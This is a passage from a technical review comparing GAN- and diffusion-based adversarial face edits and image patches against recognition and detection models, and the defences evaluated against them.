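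The limits of the two attacks are in different units, so it is fairer to compare them at settings where people recognise the edited faces about equally often. By this measure, DiffPrivate misleads the model far more than BoundStyle. People recognised 48.2% of faces at BoundStyle's limit of 2 and 47.0% at DiffPrivate's limit of 6, but the model's accuracy on LFW was 70.8% against BoundStyle and 33.8% against DiffPrivate.

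### Evidence of hidden pixel noise

DiffPrivate may have this advantage because some of its effect comes from changes that people can't see. Shapira and colleagues give several pieces of evidence for this.

Simple filters that remove fine detail, such as JPEG compression, blurring and reducing the number of colour levels, raised accuracy by at most 6 points against BoundStyle and by up to about 32 points against DiffPrivate. In one case, DiffPrivate had cut a model's accuracy from 99.1% to 38.0%, and reducing the number of colour levels brought it back to 69.9%, so about half of the drop depended on fine detail.

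Adding images with small pixel perturbations to a model's training had a similarly uneven effect. It raised the model's accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points but changed its accuracy against BoundStyle by about one point in either direction.

They also broke down the changes between each original and edited image by frequency. Low frequencies describe broad changes, such as a shift in lighting, and high frequencies describe fine ones. More than 90% of BoundStyle's change lay within a radius of about 15 from the lowest frequency, while DiffPrivate's extended to about 30. This is weaker evidence, because visible changes such as redrawn hair or skin texture would also add higher frequencies.

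The five main directions in which BoundStyle's latent changes varied corresponded to an older face, different lighting and nose shape, a younger and smoother face, a turned head, and small changes in face width. People can name these changes, so BoundStyle fits the word "semantic" better than DiffPrivate does.

Le and Carlsson's own account supports the conclusion. They wanted perturbations that people would not perceive, and describe making images with "hidden features that do not match their visual representation". In their tests on one set of celebrity portraits, however, DiffPrivate still prevented a match 92% to 98% of the time after each of six simple filters.

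The settings probably explain much of this difference. Le and Carlsson used a stricter threshold, which accepted only one in 1,000 pairs of strangers as a match and so made it easier to stop two photographs from matching. They also allowed up to 250 rounds, while Shapira and colleagues limited the size of the change and stopped at 70. An attack that has gone well past the threshold can still succeed after a filter removes some of its effect.

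### Which kind of edit transfers better?

Shapira and colleagues measure transfer by dividing an attack's success rate on other models by its success rate on the model it was made against, so a score of 1 means the attack works equally well on both. BoundStyle scored 0.76 on LFW and 0.86 on VGG-Face, while DiffPrivate scored 0.43 and 0.68.

This ratio favours an attack that starts from a lower success rate. On VGG-Face, BoundStyle succeeded about 63% of the time on the models it was made against, and DiffPrivate about 84%. Multiplying each rate by its ratio gives success rates of roughly 54% and 57% on other models, so the two attacks on VGG-Face were about equally dangerous to an unseen system. On LFW the same calculation gives about 41% for BoundStyle and 28% for DiffPrivate.

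BoundStyle's edits may also transfer well because many of them make the person look like someone else, which should stop any competent model from matching the photographs. The scores come from the largest limits, at which people recognised only a third of BoundStyle's faces.

Le and Carlsson, by contrast, found that DiffPrivate transferred much better than GAN attacks. Across three unseen models and two sets of portraits, it prevented a match 86.5% to 98.5% of the time. StyleAdv, which searches StyleGAN's latent space, did so 20.5% to 75.5% of the time, and AMT-GAN, the make-up method, at most 5.1%. DiffPrivate's images were also closer to the originals on LPIPS, at 0.05 and 0.06 compared with 0.14 and 0.16 for StyleAdv.

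The two groups stopped the attack at different points. Le and Carlsson checked the image against a second model, the validator, and continued if it still recognised the face. This selects images that mislead more than one model. Shapira and colleagues stopped DiffPrivate as soon as it had fooled the model under attack. When they turned off early stopping, DiffPrivate's score on LFW rose from 0.43 to between 0.53 and 0.61. They warn that the scores are not directly comparable, but early stopping probably accounts for part of the gap.

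Xue and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to prefer diffusion models. They argue that a perturbation transfers when it consists of features that many models rely on, so a generator that has learned such features should produce perturbations that transfer. They cite a proof that classifiers built from diffusion models are robust to small perturbations, and note that GANs have no such guarantee. But the proof doesn't show that a diffusion model's images will mislead other classifiers, and BoundStyle's scores suggest that GANs do better.

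TRAIL, a diffusion attack, retrains the diffusion model's weights on each photograph before generating the altered version. Its experiments include no GAN attack, so they do not show whether diffusion models work better than GANs. Images made against a ResNet-50 misled seven other classifiers 75.1% of the time on average, compared with 67.3% for the best earlier diffusion attack and 48.9% for the best attack that only changes colours. The TRAIL images also raised the error rate of LLaVA, a vision-language model, from 6.9% to 25.1%.

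*Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) also directly compares a latent-diffusion attack with CLIP2Protect, which uses StyleGAN. The diffusion attack protected more photographs on three of four unseen models, with its largest lead on MobileFace (85.0% against 62.8%), but CLIP2Protect protected more on FaceNet (93.5% against 87.0%).

### Subjects, quality, control and speed

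Text-guided diffusion models suit attackers who want a patch with an unusual subject. BigGAN can generate only ImageNet classes, and a StyleGAN usually generates only one kind of subject. Lin and colleagues can change the subject by changing the prompt, sometimes with little loss of attack strength. Against YOLOv4-tiny, a patch showing a car reduced mAP to 7.75%, and one showing a dog reduced it to 8.45%. The subject mattered more on YOLOv4, where a princess patch left mAP at 24.47%, ten points higher than their best patch did. The wide range of subjects comes from the training data rather than from diffusion itself, since Chen and colleagues' diffusion model generates only cats.

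Diffusion models also tend to produce better images. *DiffProtect* (2023), another diffusion attack on face recognition, notes that they outperform GANs on many image-generation tasks and cover more of the variety in real images. Le and Carlsson found that their method preserved backgrounds, hands, phones and hats in photographs of people, while StyleGAN tends to distort them. Pivotal tuning reduces this distortion but requires adjusting the generator's weights for the photographs being edited.

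The two approaches give the attacker different kinds of control. BadPatch can start from any picture the attacker supplies and cut the patch to any outline, although irregular patches were harder to make effective than square ones. BoundStyle gives finer control than DiffPrivate over how far a face changes. Human recognition fell steadily as BoundStyle's limit rose, but it was nearly the same at DiffPrivate's limits of 2 and 3, and again at 4 and 5.

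Speed matters more when the attacker or defender needs many images. Someone printing one T-shirt can wait for a diffusion model, but a developer who wants to train a face-recognition model on fresh attacks needs tens of thousands of edited faces in every pass through the data. To do this, Shapira and colleagues cut BoundStyle from 30 rounds to three, and training still took about four days on eight graphics processors.

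## Defences against generated patches and semantic attacks

Every defence relies on assumptions about the attack. A certificate against small perturbations covers only images within its norm limit, which excludes Song and colleagues' generated digits and an adversarial picture of a dog printed on a shirt. A filter that detects speckle may also miss the dog if the picture is smooth. A certificate based on masking requires only that the patch is below a certain size, whatever it depicts. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that each defence tends to suit particular attacks and that none covers them all.

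A defence can also look strong because nobody has tested it against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and tries to get past it. Without that test, a good result shows only how the defence handles attackers who are unaware of it.

### Masking with a guarantee

*PatchGuard* (2020) provides a provable defence by combining masking with a network whose internal features each depend on a small part of the image. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) works with any classifier because it masks the image itself.

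The defender first decides how large a patch to guard against. The defender then chooses a set of masks such that, wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely. For a 32 by 32 pixel patch in a 224 by 224 pixel image, a grid of 36 masks is enough if each is 64 by 64 pixels. The method then works as follows:

1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the 36 masked images. If they all get the same label, output it.
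2. Otherwise, note the majority label and take each mask that led to a different one. Keep that mask in place, add each of the 36 masks as a second mask, and classify the results.
3. If all the two-mask images get the same label as that first mask gave alone, output that label.
4. If no mask passes this test, output the majority label.

Suppose the classifier labels the unpatched photograph correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. Then no patch of the permitted size can change the output. To see why, let M be a mask that covers the patch. With M in place, the patched and unpatched photographs are identical, so the classifier is right whatever second mask the defender adds. There are three cases:

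- If all the labels in step 1 agree, they are correct, because M's label is one of them.
- If they disagree and the majority is right, every dissenting mask has a wrong label. Each one fails step 3, because adding M brings back the correct label. The method outputs the majority label.
- If they disagree and the majority is wrong, M is one of the dissenters, and it passes step 3 with the correct label. Any dissenter with a wrong label fails as before.

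The argument does not depend on the patch's pixels, so it holds for both noise and a GAN-generated flower, even if the attacker knows the method.

However, a photograph gets this guarantee only if the classifier is right under all 666 combinations of masks, which is a demanding condition. Two masks of 64 by 64 pixels can hide 16% of the image. Doan and colleagues' flower patches covered 10% to 20% of the image, and guarding against a 20% patch with the same number of masks would require masks of 120 by 120 pixels. Two of those can hide more than half the image. An attacker who enlarges a natural-looking patch to compensate for its weakness therefore also makes the guarantee harder to obtain.

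ObjectSeeker extends masking to object detectors, but it needs an assumption about how many patches a scene contains, and the computation required grows exponentially with that number. If the assumption is wrong, ObjectSeeker can perform worse than no defence. In *DISPATCH*, Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025) put a GAN patch on every person in each photograph but ran ObjectSeeker with settings that assumed a single patch. Faster R-CNN's mAP was 71.3% with no defence and 27.4% with ObjectSeeker. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, adding a second patch barely changed ObjectSeeker's score, perhaps because the researchers had configured it for two.

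### A benchmark of patch removal

Most defences for object detectors try to find the patch and remove it before the detector runs, but they offer no guarantee. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, published in August 2025, compares nine of these defences and two certified ones. The 94 test patches were made with 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, and each was pasted into 1,000 photographs. Eight of the methods produced a patch for every detector. These eight include Hu and colleagues' GAN method and Lin and colleagues' diffusion method, both used to make patches that look like dogs. The attacker had full access to the detector but, in the main tests, did not design patches to get past the defence.

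The defences SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard learn to recognise patches from examples. PAD, from Jing and colleagues (2024), needs no examples and looks for regions that differ from their surroundings in meaning and texture. NutNet, from *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024), trains an autoencoder on clean images only and masks any block that the autoencoder reproduces badly. DIFFender uses a text-guided diffusion model to locate the patch and repaint the area.

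The table gives average precision for people in per cent, so higher numbers mean a better defence:

| Defence | Thys and colleagues (pixels) | T-SEA (pixels) | Hu and colleagues (GAN) | Lin and colleagues (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.89 | 36.57 | 73.48 | 71.23 |
| SAC | 52.37 | 48.79 | 73.47 | 71.42 |
| Adyolo | 57.34 | 56.30 | 75.48 | 72.16 |
| DIFFender | 51.59 | 47.58 | 67.51 | 72.08 |
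| NutNet | 72.32 | 68.03 | 80.50 | 81.32 |
| PAD | 68.36 | 73.55 | 83.15 | 84.59 |
| NAPGuard | 74.36 | 79.21 | 81.26 | 74.01 |

The defences added few points under the natural-looking patches, and DIFFender made detection worse under the GAN patches. But these patches had done less damage to begin with. The detectors averaged 92.70% on unpatched photographs, so a defence could recover at most about 19 points under the GAN patches, compared with about 59 under the patches of Thys and colleagues. PAD recovered about 50% of the loss under the GAN patches and 59% under those of Thys and colleagues. NAPGuard had a wider gap, recovering 40% and 69%, and SAC recovered nothing under the GAN patches.

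Natural-looking patches are therefore harder to remove, but not by enough to make up for being weaker attacks to begin with. With every defence in the table, detectors found people more reliably under the GAN patches than under either kind of pixel-optimised patch. The diffusion patches were the most damaging of the four only against NAPGuard, and by a third of a point. An attacker who doesn't care whether people notice the patch would do better with a pixel-optimised one in nearly every case.

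The best defences have drawbacks. PAD takes about half a minute per image, and in a physical test with 30 printed patches, several other defences outperformed it because it sometimes mistook people for patches. NutNet is much faster, but the benchmark's supplement reports that it lowers average precision on unpatched photographs by about three points. NAPGuard has almost no effect on precision for such photographs.

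### NAPGuard, a detector for natural-looking patches

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NAPGuard*, retrained a YOLOv5 detector to find only one class of object, patches. They believed that the misleading part of a patch lies mostly in its high-frequency detail, and that natural-looking patches are hard to find because this detail resembles that of their surroundings. During training, the detector therefore sees each photograph x together with a sharpened copy:

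G(x) = x − ∇²x

At each pixel, ∇²x is the sum of the four neighbouring values minus four times the pixel's own value. If a pixel has the value 0.6 and its neighbours are all 0.5, then ∇²x = 2.0 − 2.4 = −0.4, and the sharpened value is 1.0. Sharpening brings out fine detail everywhere, so the patch stands out less. The training loss is

(1 − α) · L_d + α · L_a + β · L_p

L_d and L_a measure how well the detector finds the patch in the original and the sharpened copy, respectively. L_p is the squared distance between the features the detector computes for the two, so minimising it trains the detector to produce similar features for both. When the detector is in use, a further step blurs regions with strong low-frequency content, which should make the patch stand out again.

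The training data contained 25 patches, 15 of them natural-looking. The table gives average precision for finding patches rather than people, in per cent:

| Patches | Plain YOLOv5, same data | With sharpened copies | Full NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 87.83 | 96.89 | 96.95 |
| Hu and colleagues (GAN) | 68.00 | 88.00 | 88.27 |
| Lin and colleagues (diffusion) | 54.48 | 98.59 | 98.66 |
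| Cartoon patches | 36.23 | 86.13 | 86.07 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the sharpened copies, and the blurring adds almost nothing. This does not show that high frequencies are the reason, because training on copies altered in other ways might also have helped.

NAPGuard did much worse on other researchers' images. In the August 2025 benchmark, the overlap between the area it flagged and the actual patch was 65.18% for the patches of Thys and colleagues but 10.59% for the GAN patches. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that NAPGuard's average precision was 99.46% on the pedestrian photographs commonly used in this research, but 42.92% to 58.15% on four sets of high-resolution images. NAPGuard often drew boxes that were too small or missed the patch.

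### Fine detail or unfamiliar patches?

The benchmark's researchers dispute the idea behind NAPGuard. They compared the frequencies in several kinds of patch and found little difference in fine detail between the natural-looking ones and the rest. Wu and colleagues had concluded from a similar comparison that the fine detail of images with GAN patches was closer to that of clean images.

The benchmark study also compared kinds of patch by Fréchet inception distance. Among patches made against one transformer-based detector, those of Thys and colleagues were at a distance of 61 from the T-SEA patches and 120 from the GAN patches. The study concludes that a defence misses natural-looking patches because they come from a different data distribution. On this account, a trained defence misses the dog patch because it learned what patches look like from blotchy examples. The GAN patches were not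 especially close to clean images either, at a distance of 112, compared with 102 for the patches of Thys and colleagues.

A texture patch in the supplement, made against YOLOv2, also got past NAPGuard and Adyolo even though it did not look natural. It was far from every other kind of patch, which fits the explanation well.

The explanation works less well for NutNet, which is trained without patches, so all patches should be equally unfamiliar to it. Yet it recovered only 37% of the loss under the GAN patches, compared with 65% under those of Thys and colleagues. NutNet masks only what its autoencoder reproduces badly, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs probably reproduces a dog better than it reproduces bright blotches.

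The researchers also retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on 56,400 of their images, which raised average precision for people by a mean of 15.09 points across 21 combinations of defence and attack. The mean gain is about 12.5 points without SAC's result against AdvCloak, a pixel-optimised patch, where average precision rose from 4.17% to 71.29%. The three defences gained 5.6 to 6.8 points against the GAN patches and 7.6 to 14.3 against the diffusion patches. The retrained NAPGuard reached more than 85% against both.

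Those gains may not extend to new GAN patches, because the training and test images seem to contain the same GAN patches on different photographs. The researchers held out two attacks for testing, AdvCloak and a T-shirt pattern, but both were optimised without an image generator. The GAN patches in the benchmark all depicted dogs, so it is unknown whether a retrained defence would detect Hu and colleagues' peacock patch.

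Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested detectors on patches they had not been trained on. Features from a convolutional network worked best on patches seen in training, while features from a vision transformer worked better on new ones. But the ten patches came from direct optimisation rather than a GAN.

### Repainting the image

Instead of blacking out a suspected patch, Ma and colleagues' DISPATCH repaints it:

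1. Divide the image into a 32 by 32 checkerboard.
2. Hide the "black" squares and have a diffusion model fill them in from the "white" ones, then do the reverse.
3. Combine the newly painted squares into a complete image.
4. Compare it with the original pixel by pixel, and divide the pixels into those that changed a lot and those that changed little.
5. Replace only the pixels that changed a lot.

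Step 4 always produces two groups, so DISPATCH repaints part of every photograph, even one with no patch. This does little harm, because the replacement usually resembles the original. On clean photographs, mAP was slightly higher with DISPATCH than without it.

The table shows mAP in per cent for patches that Ma and colleagues made with Hu and colleagues' GAN method:

| Detector | Clean, no defence | GAN patch, no defence | NutNet | PAD | DISPATCH |
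|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 91.0 | 70.7 | 74.6 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 96.3 | 71.3 | 75.0 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| DETR | 94.5 | 87.7 | 89.9 | 88.6 | 92.5 |

DISPATCH recovered about two thirds of the performance YOLOv3 lost to the GAN-generated patch, and 98% of what it lost to the pixel-optimised patch of Thys and colleagues. PAD had slightly higher average recall (the share of people found) than DISPATCH for all three detectors, but it took more than a minute per image, compared with 0.32 seconds for DISPATCH. Ma and colleagues' physical test used only a pixel-optimised patch, so the result for the GAN patch comes only from digital tests.

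### Attackers who know the patch defence

Ma and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack on DISPATCH. They added a term to the attacker's loss that rewards patches for changing little when repainted. This term made GAN patches less effective. YOLOv3's mAP with no defence rose from 70.7% to between 76.5% and 82.6%, and with DISPATCH it stayed at 84.5% or above. When they tracked the gradients of the original loss and the added term for a pixel-optimised patch, the two pointed in largely opposite directions.

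This test is useful, but a stronger one is possible. The attacker's two terms reward a patch for fooling the undefended detector and for surviving the repainting. An attacker could instead optimise the patch directly for the detector's errors on DISPATCH's finished output. Ma and colleagues also tried only three weights for the new term. Even the smallest noticeably weakened the attack, so a lower weight might have worked better.

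The benchmark's supplement discusses ten defences, of which only five (SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet) had been tested against adaptive attacks in their own papers. The researchers repeated those attacks and designed new ones for the other five. To attack NAPGuard, they added its output to the patch's loss, so that the search for a patch also lowered NAPGuard's confidence. Among the defences that locate patches with a detection or segmentation network, only PAD remained largely unaffected, and SAC was easy to bypass.

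PAD's result may be due more to a weak attack than to the defence itself. The researchers could not compute gradients through PAD, so they made the patch resemble its surroundings instead. An evolution strategy like Lapid and colleagues' needs no gradients. At half a minute per query, 110,000 queries would take 38 days on one machine, but an attacker with many machines could attempt it.

Zmask detects unusually strong activity inside the target model, and Jedi detects areas of high entropy, where pixel values vary widely. Both defences remained fairly effective. The benchmark's researchers argue that a patch needs these properties to work, so suppressing them weakens the attack. This argument is less convincing for natural-looking patches, because a picture of a dog can mislead a detector without especially varied pixel values.

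### Training on variations made by a GAN

Removing patches does not help against attacks that age a face or turn a head, because there is no separate object to find. The main alternative is adversarial training on generated variations instead of small perturbations.

In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (2020), Gowal, Qin and colleagues separated the parts of StyleGAN's latent code that determine an image's label from those that don't. They kept the label-determining parts fixed, searched for changes to the others that misled the classifier, such as different make-up or skin tone, and trained the classifier on the resulting images. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues extended the idea in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), varying features from pose to fine colour so that the classifier would also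 resist attacks not used in training. For patches, Kumar and Agarwal describe Vax-a-Net, which uses a GAN to generate effective patches and trains models to resist them.

Shapira and colleagues applied this approach to face recognition in 2026 with StyleAT. Face recognition makes it harder because the model must tell apart people it has never seen. StyleAT trains on the fast, three-step version of BoundStyle. At the largest limit, three steps cut an undefended ResNet's accuracy to 51.2% and 30 steps cut it to 39.5%, so the first three steps cause most of the loss.

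Each round of training uses three versions of a photograph: the original, one edited by BoundStyle, and the edited one with a small pixel perturbation added. The third version is meant to counter the pixel noise that DiffPrivate seems to hide in its edits. For each version, the model is trained to reduce the triplet loss

max(0, s_n − s_p + μ)

Here s_p is its similarity to another photograph of the same person, s_n is its similarity to the most similar photograph of a different person in the batch, and μ is a margin. If s_p = 0.5, s_n = 0.4 and μ = 0.2, the loss is 0.1. The loss is zero when s_p exceeds s_n by at least μ.

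Shapira and colleagues then attacked the retrained model with full access to its weights. Because the defence is part of the model, this is a test against an attacker who knows it. The table gives the ResNet's accuracy in per cent:

| Attack | Limit | LFW, undefended | LFW, StyleAT | VGG-Face, undefended | VGG-Face, StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle | 1 | 93.5 | 97.7 | 84.0 | 88.5 |
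| | 2 | 70.8 | 84.3 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| | 3 | 39.5 | 50.7 | 34.6 | 35.3 |
| DiffPrivate | 4 | 71.8 | 86.6 | 30.3 | 41.9 |
| | 6 | 33.8 | 47.2 | 17.4 | 18.1 |

StyleAT helped most at moderate limits on LFW. On VGG-Face, it gained less than one point against either attack at the largest limits. All its confidence intervals on VGG-Face overlap those of the undefended model, partly because the test used only 156 pairs of photographs. Training did not reduce accuracy on unaltered faces.

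The row for BoundStyle's largest limit should count for less than the others, because people recognised only a third of those faces. The retrained ResNet's 50.7% on LFW is well above that. It isn't clear that a system should accept a face that most people take for someone else. A model trained to overlook a different nose or apparent age might also be easier to fool into accepting an impostor, but Shapira and colleagues did not test impersonation attacks.

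The improvement looks much larger against an attacker who doesn't know about StyleAT and makes the edits on the undefended model, with accuracy rising by up to 33.3 points against BoundStyle and 50.9 against DiffPrivate. A company that retrains its model could therefore again recognise many of the photographs that people have edited for privacy and already posted.

A deepfake detector could flag edited faces. Shapira and colleagues object that many edits, such as beauty filters, are harmless, and that the system would still have to identify the person in the picture.

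### Cleaning a face with a diffusion model

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds random noise to the input and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The noise masks a faint adversarial pattern, and the model is unlikely to restore that pattern because ordinary photographs don't contain it. But a change such as making a face older or turning the head affects thousands of pixels, so it remains visible through the noise, and the diffusion model preserves it as part of a normal face.

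Shapira and colleagues' results fit this account. DiffPure raised a ResNet's accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 36.6 points, more than simple filters such as JPEG compression did. It lowered accuracy against BoundStyle by up to 6.0 points, perhaps because repainting an already altered face removes more of what identifies the person. Training on the wrong kind of attack can also lower accuracy. DOA, which trains face-recognition models on adversarial patches, improved the ResNet's accuracy against DiffPrivate on LFW but reduced it from 39.5% to 35.4% against BoundStyle at its largest limit.

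Shapira and colleagues tested DiffPure only with images made against the undefended model. An attacker who knew about the cleaning step could optimise the edit to survive it, so DiffPure's gain against DiffPrivate might shrink.
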